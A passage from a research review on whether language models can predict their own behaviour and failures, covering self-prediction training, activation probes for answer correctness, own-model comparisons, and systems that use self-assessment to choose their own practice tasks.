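- **Deviations.** The model sees examples of the same sort and predicts how far it would differ from a typical language model. If it would say "yes" 17 fewer times, the target is −17.
- **Single outputs.** The model sees one prompt and predicts a property of its next response, such as the second word. This set has 30,000 examples and follows Binder and colleagues' method.

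The researchers kept some categories out of training and used 40 of them to test the models that had been trained on rates. The correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose in all four models, from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is some of the better evidence that model-specific predictions can carry over to new categories. However, the task was easy to transfer to because the format stayed the same and the prompt contained examples that the model could answer for itself. Two of the models already had correlations of 0.76 before training. The researchers used the other models' average behaviour as the control, rather than a second model trained on the same record, which might have learned to predict the gaps as well.

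Training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. The gap moved by an average of 4 points in DeepSeek, 5 in Gemma, 12 in Qwen2.5-72B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model trained this way partly describes how it behaved before training, and Llama is their main example. Their published figures support this for Qwen, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. But Llama's correlations, as labelled, show the opposite pattern, with 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new. Either the labels are wrong, or Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old.

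Outside those categories, the gains were limited. On the demographic bias evaluation, self-reports improved in all four models after training on rates. But for three of them, other models' average behaviour also became a better predictor of their behaviour, because training had made them more like other models. Subtracting that effect leaves gains in correlation of 0.07 to 0.29. Training on deviations increased the remaining gain to 0.40 for Gemma, but the remaining gain was 0.11 for Llama, and there was no gain for DeepSeek. On Capability, self-reports got slightly worse for most of the trained models.

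The difference between predicting responses and self-reporting behaviour was clearest after training on single outputs. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of its responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on held-out categories, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Results for the other three models in this test were similar.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its next response, so training only has to connect that information to the reply. A rate across many situations isn't in the activations for any one prompt, so the model has to memorize the rate for each kind of situation. They propose testing this interpretation with a probe. It would explain why text models in other studies learned to judge single questions in new subjects, while Kim and Moon's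 image models learned little about how whole kinds rank.

### Predicting accuracy and the effects of edits

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, count any correct prediction of a model's own behaviour as self-modeling, whether it comes from self-knowledge or from general knowledge. In one of their nine tasks, self-accuracy, the model estimates the probability that it will answer a question correctly. By default, the prompt includes the correct answer, so the model only has to judge whether its own answer would match. This is quite different from judging its answer without knowing the correct one.

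Models' predictions can still be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 once gave itself a 60% chance of matching the answer key on a question about social stereotypes, then missed on all five attempts. The score for a prediction *p* when the true rate is *q* is 1 − (*p* − *q*)², so this prediction scored 0.64. Because a poor prediction can score that high, Zeng and colleagues report skill, which is the score minus the score for always predicting the model's average.

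Three small models were trained with reinforcement learning on questions from about 100 datasets, then tested on four datasets left out of training. Training on a mixture of tasks raised average skill in all three, though Qwen3-8B improved only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.120 out of a maximum of 1.

Some of the learning carried over to other kinds of prediction. Llama-3.1-8B trained only to predict how often an edit to the prompt would change its answer, and its average skill across all nine tasks rose from −0.007 to 0.070. Transfer between particular tasks was uneven. Supervised training on the same task lowered Llama's average skill to −0.069, largely because the model wrote gibberish when a question came in an unfamiliar format, which is weak evidence about what it had learned about itself.

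Zeng and colleagues found that models don't consistently predict their own behavior better than other models do. Qwen could predict how often an edit would change Llama's answer better than Llama itself could. But when Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were compared with each other, each had an advantage in predicting its own behavior, so the result depends on the pair.

A weaker model can have some self-knowledge even if a stronger model predicts it better. Suppose Llama scores 0.10 at predicting itself and 0.06 at predicting Qwen, while Qwen scores 0.14 at predicting itself and 0.12 at predicting Llama. Qwen outscores Llama by 0.02 at predicting Llama and by 0.08 at predicting Qwen, so the average own-model advantage is ½ (−0.02 + 0.08), or 0.03. Qwen was the stronger model on this benchmark before training, so its success at predicting Llama is weak evidence that Llama lacks self-knowledge.

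Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made a more evenly matched comparison in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They built a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15.

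These questions test whether learned self-prediction carries over, though not whether the model can forecast its success, since it answers them after seeing its own response. After training on about 37,000 questions, Qwen3-8B improved considerably on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source. It also improved in a setting it hadn't been trained on, where the prompt contained a hint and the model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, improved on these tests too.

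The larger model was still badly calibrated on the hints. When the hint was a user's opinion, the trained model recognized only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer, though it never reported a change that hadn't happened. Its AUROC was much better than these decisions suggest. As in several studies of correctness, the model's ranking of cases carried over better than the level of its probabilities.

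Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and did the same with questions about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models. So the training generalized, but other models could apparently learn or infer what it taught. This is direct evidence against treating success on new questions as a sign of introspection.

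The question isn't fully settled. Karvonen and colleagues report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) found an own-model advantage with the same two models, using only planted hints. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the general pattern before it can learn anything specific to itself. Planted hints are uniform, so the general pattern would be quick to learn. With more varied questions, 23,944 examples may have been too few for a model to learn more than the general pattern. Training on increasing amounts of data would distinguish these explanations, because an own-model advantage should eventually appear if the second is right.

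Nearly all these tests concern outputs and tendencies, so they bear only indirectly on whether a model can learn its own weaknesses. The closest evidence on correctness is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found a small own-model advantage on trivia after training, and Yang and colleagues reported one on programming in a comparison with a weaker model, OLMoE. Moran and Whiting found no such advantage in the confidence of 20 models not trained for the task, and Kim and Moon's image models did no better overall when trained on their own accuracy than when trained on another model's.

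### Whether a generic forecast is enough

A developer with a hundred unmarked programs mainly wants to know which ones are likely to be wrong. A forecast that identifies them is useful even if it would identify much the same programs for another model. On tasks like Capability, where about 96% of the reliable variation is shared, a forecast that captured all of the shared difficulty would lose very little by leaving out the model's peculiarities. The developer could also get the forecast from a different, perhaps more capable model, without training the first one.

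However, generic forecasts can be inaccurate. Other models' results had a correlation of +0.83 with a model's accuracy across subjects, but models' predictions about AI in general, made from a description, had a correlation of only +0.10. When nobody can measure the model itself, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured results of a similar model or asking about AI in general. For unmarked work, usually only the second option is available, and it tells the developer what models believe is difficult for models in general, which may be wrong.

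Even a perfect generic forecast can't help a developer choose between two models. Suppose there are 100 jobs, of which both models can do 40, each can do another 20 that the other can't, and neither can do the remaining 20. A generic forecast could rank the jobs as easy, medium and hard, but it wouldn't show which model should get each medium job. A developer using it would expect to get 60 jobs done. With accurate knowledge of each model's weaknesses, the developer could get 80 done.

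A forecast based on what models usually find hard is least reliable for an unusual model. If fine-tuning has damaged one model's ability to handle dates, for example, the forecast will not account for that. Asking a second model may not help, since both may have learned the same assumptions about AI from similar text. Those assumptions may also be out of date for the newest models, which might partly explain why the strongest models in Kim and Moon's study were underconfident.

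An accurate generic forecast is probably enough to decide which of one model's jobs to check first, but it isn't enough to divide work between models or find a defect peculiar to one of them. How much it leaves out depends on the task. Blandfort and Pawar's estimates of the model-specific share range from 4% to about 97%. The highest shares are for behaviour when the model acts as an agent, not for accuracy, but long unmarked jobs may be more like those situations than like exam questions.

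A developer can put an upper limit on the value of model-specific knowledge without grading any answers, at least when each question has a single right answer. Two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so one can succeed where the other fails only on questions where they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of a new batch, knowing which model is better at which question could improve the results by at most five percentage points. If they disagree on 40%, knowledge that a generic forecast lacks may matter much more.

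## Signals of coming failure inside the model

A model's forecast about itself can be generic or wrong even when the model contains better information that its reply leaves out. Researchers can look for that information inside models whose weights are public. As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe uses those numbers to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. It requires no change to the model, unlike P(IK), the trained forecast of Kadavath and colleagues.

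### Building a probe

Researchers first have the model answer a set of questions and mark the answers. They also save the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the question. The simplest probe then needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations over the questions the model got right (μ₁) and over those it got wrong (μ₀). The difference between the averages, *w* = μ₁ − μ₀, is a direction in the space of activations. A new question with activations *h* gets the score

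score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two averages and |*w*| is the length of *w*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the averages are (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A question at (3.5, 1) is (1, 1) from the midpoint, so it scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4 and looks like one the model will get right. A question at (2.5, −1) scores −0.8, so it looks like one the model will get wrong.

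Another common probe is logistic regression, which learns weights *w* and a constant *b* and gives the probability of a right answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). The score from the difference of averages isn't a probability, and converting it to one requires measuring how often the model succeeds at each score.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't state because the activations contain much more information than the reply uses. For example, they may reflect how familiar a name is, but ordinary training on text does little to teach the model to express that as "30% sure". The probe learns how activations relate to accuracy from labels that mark each answer right or wrong, so its success is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a model's activations distinguish questions about small towns from questions about capitals, and the model usually gets the small towns wrong. A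 probe will learn to predict those failures even if nothing in the model connects small towns with being wrong.

### A direction learned on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a direction learned on one collection of questions predicts success on others. They recorded the activations of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before each model began its answer. They learned each model's direction from TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to five other collections, which covered the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, Olympic gold medalists, short sums, and GSM8K's word problems.

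They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on the same trivia marks but given only a separate text encoder's summary of the question. The other was the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each, averaged over the six models.

| Test collection | Direction in activations | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
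| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Short sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On new trivia questions, the text alone was a slightly better predictor than the activations. On people, cities and sums, the direction did much better than the text, so it must have captured something more general than which trivia topics are hard. But the largest model's stated confidence reached 0.91 on sums, compared with 0.84 for its direction, and the text did better than the direction on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B.

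As with the trained forecasts, the ranking carried over better than the level, which here is the cut-off between likely successes and likely failures. For Ministral 8B, the direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.84 on the cities questions, but with the cut-off that suited trivia, it classified them no better than chance. A direction and cut-off learned from cities classified 77% of them correctly.

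On GSM8K, the trivia direction was close to chance for every model, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts separately from success at mathematical reasoning. This is hard to judge from their test because the examples in the prompt gave only final answers. The models therefore had to solve multi-step problems without the written working they normally produce, and they got between 11% and 44% right.

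In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics problems labelled by whether the model had solved them. The models solved between 52% and 92% of the problems. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 before the model had written anything. Activations can therefore predict success at mathematics if the probe is trained on mathematics labels, so the failure on GSM8K was probably a failure to transfer from trivia.

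More reasoning made such predictions harder. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high level, but on a different set of contest problems it predicted the model's success rate even worse than the simple probe did. It is therefore unclear whether the information disappeared or only became harder to extract. This matters because the strongest current models reason at length before they answer.

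The probes also predicted how hard students had found the contest problems (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted how often the model solved them (0.40 to 0.64). Some of this gap may come from noisy labels, since GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times. But the gap was still large for the smaller models, which made fifty attempts, so the kind of difficulty that shows most clearly in the activations seems to be one the model shares with people.

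### Where the directions stop working

Most other attempts to move probes between tasks have worked less well than the one from trivia to cities. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on ten datasets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models are now old. They found that a probe works best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. A probe on those tokens can judge an answer only after the model has written it. For one Mistral model on mathematics, moving the probe from the end of the question to the answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.92.

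Even these better probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities, and sometimes did worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors failed to carry over even between question-answering tasks with a similar structure.

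*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) attributes such failures to the probes' directions. Probes trained on different tasks pointed in very different directions, and combining several probes didn't make them transfer reliably. The failed transfer is stronger evidence than the difference in direction, because two different directions can carry the same information if activations along them rise and fall together. In Moreno Cencerrado's experiment, the trivia direction was more similar to the direction for cities than to the one for sums, yet it ranked both collections about equally well.

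An early study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), suggested that training on many tasks might isolate a common signal, if one exists. The results from TriviaQA give this some support, since it was the most varied of the six collections and its direction generally carried over best.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a particularly large gap between what a model states and what a probe can detect. The researchers had models solve competition mathematics step by step, then trained a probe on the activations at the end of 100 solutions. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had the highest AUROC, 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its right solutions 4.87 out of 5 on average and its wrong ones 4.55. The probes for the other four models tested on new problems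 reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85.

When Yuan and colleagues tested the mathematics probes on ARC, a set of school science questions, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. Probes trained on ARC scored 0.63 and 0.65 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and 0.54 and 0.69 on a separate test set. Training on ARC therefore gave the smaller model's probe no advantage on that test set. There is clear evidence only for the larger model that ARC had a usable signal the mathematics probe missed.

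Yuan and colleagues also claim that the errors are invisible in the written solutions. They cite a classifier based on word frequencies, which scored only 0.59 from the first step of a solution, compared with 0.79 for a probe. But in one of their examples, the model multiplies a farmer's daily milk by 30 to get the total for a week, which any careful reader would notice. Comparing the probe with a capable model that reads the solutions would be fairer.

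### What survives in code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, distinguished two things a probe might predict: whether a program passes its tests, and whether the model's verdict on the program is right. For example, when a model correctly rejects a broken program, its verdict is right even though the program fails its tests.

Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote up to ten programs for each problem, then judged each program with a single "Yes" or "No". The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks. The table compares a probe trained on the same benchmark it was tested on, a probe trained on the other benchmark, and the probability the model gave to its one-word answer.

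| Model and test benchmark | Prediction | Probe, same benchmark | Probe, other benchmark | Yes/No probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | Program | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | Program | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | Program | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | Program | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | Verdict | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
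| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | Verdict | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | Verdict | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | Verdict | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Probes for program correctness kept some of their predictive value on the other benchmark, while those for verdicts fell to about chance. But the probability of "Yes" predicted program correctness there better than the probe in three of the four tests and about equally well in the fourth. Ranking programs by this probability requires no probe or outcome labels, so a developer with a new kind of programming task would do better to start with it.

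Much of the carryover comes from recognizing hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the problem alone, before any code existed, ranked programs about as well as a probe on the judging step (0.891 and 0.886). When Campos and colleagues trained on one programming language and tested on another, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. These signals are therefore more useful for choosing which problems need checking than for choosing the best of several programs. The study had no control using another model.

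Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the activations that determines the verdict. They learned a set of six directions in the activations. Copying one program's values along these directions into the model's run on another program also transferred the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions predicted whether the model's verdicts were right in a new programming language with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe. Probes restricted to random sets of six directions did no better than the ordinary probe. The method gave no clear advantage for gpt-oss, for predicting program correctness, or for moving between benchmarks.

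### Another model's activations

A probe that beats the question text has not passed an other-model control, because any language model might find an obscure town unfamiliar. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this. They treat the activations *h* as two parts side by side,

*h* ≈ *z*(public) ⊕ *z*(private).

The public part reflects features of the question that any model could represent, such as its subject, while the private part reflects something particular to this model, such as whether it has recalled the fact. This distinction helps frame the experiment, but nobody can directly separate the numbers into these two parts.

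Ashuach and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answer questions from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Qwen, Gemma and a text encoder of similar size as these models processed the same questions. The training labels for every probe were whether Llama's answers were correct. The own-model advantage is the AUROC of the first probe minus the highest AUROC among the others.

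They found no reliable advantage on the full test sets. Gemma had a small advantage of about 0.02 on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best for predicting the other two models, so the activations may just represent questions better.

Agreement between the models could hide a real advantage of predicting a model's success from its own activations. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations contain a good private signal of Gemma's own success, that signal also predicts Llama's results fairly well, because Llama usually succeeds and fails on the same questions. The signal does this even though it contains no information about Llama. A probe on Gemma could then predict Llama's results as well as a probe on Llama does, even if Llama has a private signal of its own.

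Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes again, using only questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and collection. When the researchers added Qwen-3-32B as a stronger comparison model, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 and remained statistically significant in seven of the nine. At the best layer, it was 0.03 to 0.08. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. Each of the three models had the advantage when it was the one being predicted, so the result can't be due to one model having better activations in general.

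The own-model advantage did not appear in mathematics. On the MATH collection, differences between the probes were close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, probes on the other models' activations usually did better, but this result rests on only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models, compared with more than 2,500 on MATH. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that difficulty in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent.

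The factual advantage is real but of little practical use. The published figures imply that the own-model probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, averaged over layers, so they barely predicted which of those questions the model would get right. The test also favours these probes somewhat. Where the two models disagree, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so any private signal of Gemma's success misleads a probe on Gemma that is predicting Llama's success. A gap still shows that at least one of the models has private information, but it exaggerates what a developer would gain on an ordinary batch of questions.

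Much of the rest of the signal seems to be familiarity with names and topics. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns from each question, the probes retained 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on factual questions and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K.

Each probe was trained and tested on the same collection, so this did not test transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed that a signal can carry over from trivia to questions about cities, but they compared it only with question text and stated confidence. Testing whether the part of the signal private to each model carries over would require training probes on several models' activations for trivia, then testing them on questions about cities where the models disagree. The closest result so far is from Kim and Moon, who found that answer probability reflected model-specific weaknesses across kinds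 of visual task.

### From a signal to a report

A developer can use a probe without the model reporting anything. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each mathematics problem to one of several models, and matched the accuracy of the best model at up to 70% lower cost. The developer's system gets the information, but the model's own forecast doesn't improve. The model can report the signal only if something connects that signal to the words of the forecast.

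Such a connection may already exist for some facts. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado et al. tested replied "I don't know" without being invited to, and the questions that drew this reply had some of the lowest scores on the trivia direction. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also cite earlier experiments in which changing activations that respond to familiar names made a chat model refuse questions or invent answers. A familiarity signal can therefore affect whether a model answers, but this doesn't show that the model can state a sensible probability of success.

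Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve the model's mathematics, with little success:

- **Removing the error direction** from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.
- **Choosing among twelve solutions** with the probe gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- **Asking for a revision** of every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points.
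- **Blending in activations** from a correct solution, in equal parts, reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't control it. The blending experiment supports this only weakly, because it replaced half of everything in the activations, not just the error signal. More importantly, all four experiments test whether the signal can correct errors. A model could flag an answer as probably wrong without being able to find the right one, and that would be enough for deciding which jobs to hand over.

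A more relevant experiment would change the activations along the probe's direction and measure whether the model's stated confidence changes too. If it changes only after self-assessment training, the training probably built the connection. The same test on an unseen task would show whether the connection holds there. Researchers would also need to check the model's forecasts against its marks, because a signal can control what a model reports without predicting whether the report is right. Campos and colleagues found directions in some layers of gpt-oss that controlled the verdict more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on them was close to chance at predicting whether the verdict was right.

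Developers could also train a model to state a probe's score. Because the probe can score new questions without an answer key, they could use any number of unmarked questions for this training. Yuan and colleagues suggest training on such signals but didn't try it. However, the model would also learn the probe's mistakes. A model trained to repeat the trivia direction's scores on GSM8K would learn to make forecasts that are close to random, and nobody could detect this from unmarked answers.

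## Using self-assessment to decide what to learn or practise next

A model that can predict its failures could use those predictions to choose its own training, by practising what it is bad at. The predictions would have to be right about tasks it hasn't learned yet, because those are the ones it is choosing among. Mistakes can also have longer-lasting effects than a wrong forecast about a single job, because a model that wrongly rates itself good at handling dates may never practise them.

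### The case for leaving the choice to the model

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents (models that use tools and memory to carry out tasks) can keep improving across different kinds of work only if they manage their own learning. They divide this into knowing what the agent can do, what tasks demand and which ways of learning work; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating whether the learning worked. Each part is "extrinsic" if people fix it in advance and "intrinsic" if the agent makes the decisions as it learns, even if a person programmed it to do so.

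Two of their examples differ in how much the system manages its own learning. STaR has a model attempt problems with known answers and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. People chose the problems and the procedure, so the learning is managed almost entirely from outside the model. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task. It did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts, though its method of learning each skill never changed.

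Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why fixed procedures eventually fail. A procedure designed for one domain may not work in another. For example, a procedure that trains on correct answers can't be used for a task with no answer key. An agent can also outgrow its procedure, for example by becoming better at solving problems than at judging its own solutions.

To plan what to learn in a new domain, an agent has to judge its weaknesses there before anyone has marked its work, so its self-knowledge has to carry over from earlier domains. Liu and van der Schaar don't show that agents can do this. They cite evidence that models can sort mathematics problems by the skills required and pick out useful training tasks, but they accept that agents can't reliably assess whether they can perform a task. They suggest that reflection on learning could work in much the same way in every domain, provided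 that the agent can represent its progress in each one. But whether agents can do that in a new domain is a large part of what is in doubt. Voyager is weak evidence that they can, because its measures of progress included the number of different items it had crafted, which the game records.

They describe their evidence as preliminary and don't recommend full autonomy, since an agent left alone could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from what people want. *Hyperagents* (2026) offers some later support. Agents that could rewrite their own improvement procedure began to measure their performance and diagnose faults without instructions to do so. But the system scored them on set tasks throughout, so these agents didn't have to judge unscored work either.

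### Setting tasks of the right difficulty

A model learns little from a task it always solves, and a task it always fails gives it no right answer to reinforce. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, trained a model to aim between the two. They call the method self-aware reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, writes a short Python program with an input, predicts how many of eight attempts to work out the output will succeed, and then makes the attempts. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the right output. The reward for the prediction is

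1 − |actual success rate − predicted success rate|.

If the model predicts five successes and gets two, it earns 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

The prompt asks the model for tasks of medium difficulty, 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 8. This reward doesn't favour such tasks, because a correct prediction about a trivial program gets the same reward. Learning to predict difficulty should help the model follow the prompt. During training, its success rate on its own tasks fell from a high level to about 60%, so the tasks became harder.

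The average prediction reward rose from 0.2 to over 0.6, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as growing awareness of the model's limits. However, a model that always predicted four successes out of eight would never be off by more than half, so it would score at least 0.5 on any set of tasks. A score somewhat above 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. The starting score is so low that many early replies may have failed to follow the required format.

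The predictions have a second use. When every attempt at a task fails, the system can ask a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for a solution. It favours tasks that the small model predicted would be hard and that look unfamiliar, judging by the probabilities the model assigns to text. Zhang and colleagues measure how far each of these two scores lies above the average for recent tasks, in standard deviations, and average the two to get *z*. With their default settings, the probability of asking for help is

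Φ(5(*z* − 1.31)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 6% at *z* = 1 and 93% at *z* = 1.6. The system asked for help on 157 of 12,800 tasks.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on tests the model hadn't trained on. Absolute Zero is an earlier system in which a model also sets its own programming tasks but doesn't predict their difficulty.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
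|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 51.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 22.3 | 53.0 |
| Difficulty prediction, no help | 28.0 | 53.3 |
| Difficulty prediction, help on selected tasks | 32.3 | 53.9 |
| Difficulty prediction, help on shuffled tasks | 28.4 | 53.6 |

The model improved a good deal on the mathematics tests, which were a new kind of task. But Zhang and colleagues scored its difficulty predictions only on programs it had written itself. The experiment shows that problem-solving carried over from programming to mathematics, but not whether self-assessment did.

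It also doesn't establish that better self-assessment caused the improvement. The model was told to aim for medium difficulty as well as to predict difficulty, and that instruction might have helped by itself. The right comparison would be a model with the same instruction but no reward for accurate predictions. The shuffled condition is a better control, and it suggests that it matters which tasks get outside help. But the system chose those tasks by unfamiliarity as well as predicted difficulty, and only after all attempts at them had failed, so it already had a measured success rate of zero for them. About half the advantage over shuffling came from a single mathematics contest.

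### Writing practice material for one problem

*Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (Kaya and Rui, 2026) describes MASS, a system that chooses its practice more narrowly. When Llama-3.1-8B receives a mathematics problem, it writes six related problems with solutions, trains on them briefly, and then attempts the original. The weight changes are temporary.

The model first learns what makes a good exercise by going through this process on problems with an outside check. It writes twelve exercises for each problem, and a small scoring model gives each one a weight *s*ᵢ. The model then trains on the weighted exercises, and its performance on the original problem determines how much credit each exercise gets.

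With a single training step of size α, the model's weights change from θ to

θ′ = θ − α Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for exercise *i*, the direction in which the error on that exercise rises fastest. If *G* is the gradient for the original problem at θ′, then giving exercise *i* slightly more weight reduces the error on the original problem at a rate of α(*g*ᵢ · *G*). This rate determines the exercise's reward. Suppose *G* is (1, 1). An exercise with gradient (2, 1) gets 3α, because learning it also helps with the original problem, while one with gradient (1, −2) gets −α. Kaya and Rui use two steps instead of one, but the principle is the same.

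During training, MASS uses an outside check, either a worked solution or a verifier that marks the model's attempts. At test time it has neither, and nobody checks the solutions the model writes for its own exercises. MASS is therefore one of the few systems here that adapt to unmarked problems.

On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the verifier version raised accuracy from 43.6% to 59.0%, and the version trained on worked solutions raised it to 54.1%. An untrained model that practised on its own exercises reached 46.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics reached 49.1%. Practising on problems drawn from the training collection lowered accuracy to 41.2%, so the choice of exercises matters. However, the 1,000 training problems came from the same collection as the test, so only the test questions were new.

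The model never states what it is bad at, and Kaya and Rui didn't measure whether its exercises match its weaknesses. The largest relative gain was in intermediate algebra, where the model started weakest and its accuracy nearly doubled. This might mean that the exercises target weaknesses, but a low score is also easier to double. The exercises may just resemble the problem the model was given, in which case they would help other models just as much. Giving them to a second model would test this. The training also rewarded the model directly for solving problems, and the results don't include the trained model's score without its practice session, so some of the 15-point gain may be ordinary improvement at mathematics.

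### Diagnosing another model

In *SkillMentor*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the mentor, to diagnose the weaknesses of another, the executor, whose weights they kept fixed. The mentor could help only by writing skills, which are short instructions that the executor adds to its prompt when they seem relevant. The executor worked in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and on BFCLv3, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly.

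The mentor has 4 billion parameters. In each round it explores the environment for ten steps and proposes eight tasks. The executor and a stronger reference model both attempt each task and receive a score from 0 to 1. The mentor's reward for proposing the task is

max(0, reference model's score − executor's score).

If the reference model scores 0.9 and the executor 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If both score 0.2, the reward is zero, so the mentor isn't rewarded for finding tasks that are hard for both.

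The mentor then reads the executor's failed attempt at the task with the largest gap and writes eight candidate skills. The executor retries the task with each one. A skill earns 0.3 for a valid format plus 0.7 times the improvement in score, so a valid skill that raises the executor from 0.2 to 0.8 earns 0.72. Only the best candidate can enter the library, and only if it improves the score by more than 0.5.

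The table compares the trained mentor with the same model before training and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that the researchers only prompted. Each cell gives the executor's percent accuracy on AppWorld, then on BFCLv3.

| Executor | No skills | Untrained 4B mentor | DeepSeek-V4-Flash mentor | Trained 4B mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0 / 47.8 | 34.0 / 55.4 | 37.9 / 63.5 | 41.0 / 68.2 |
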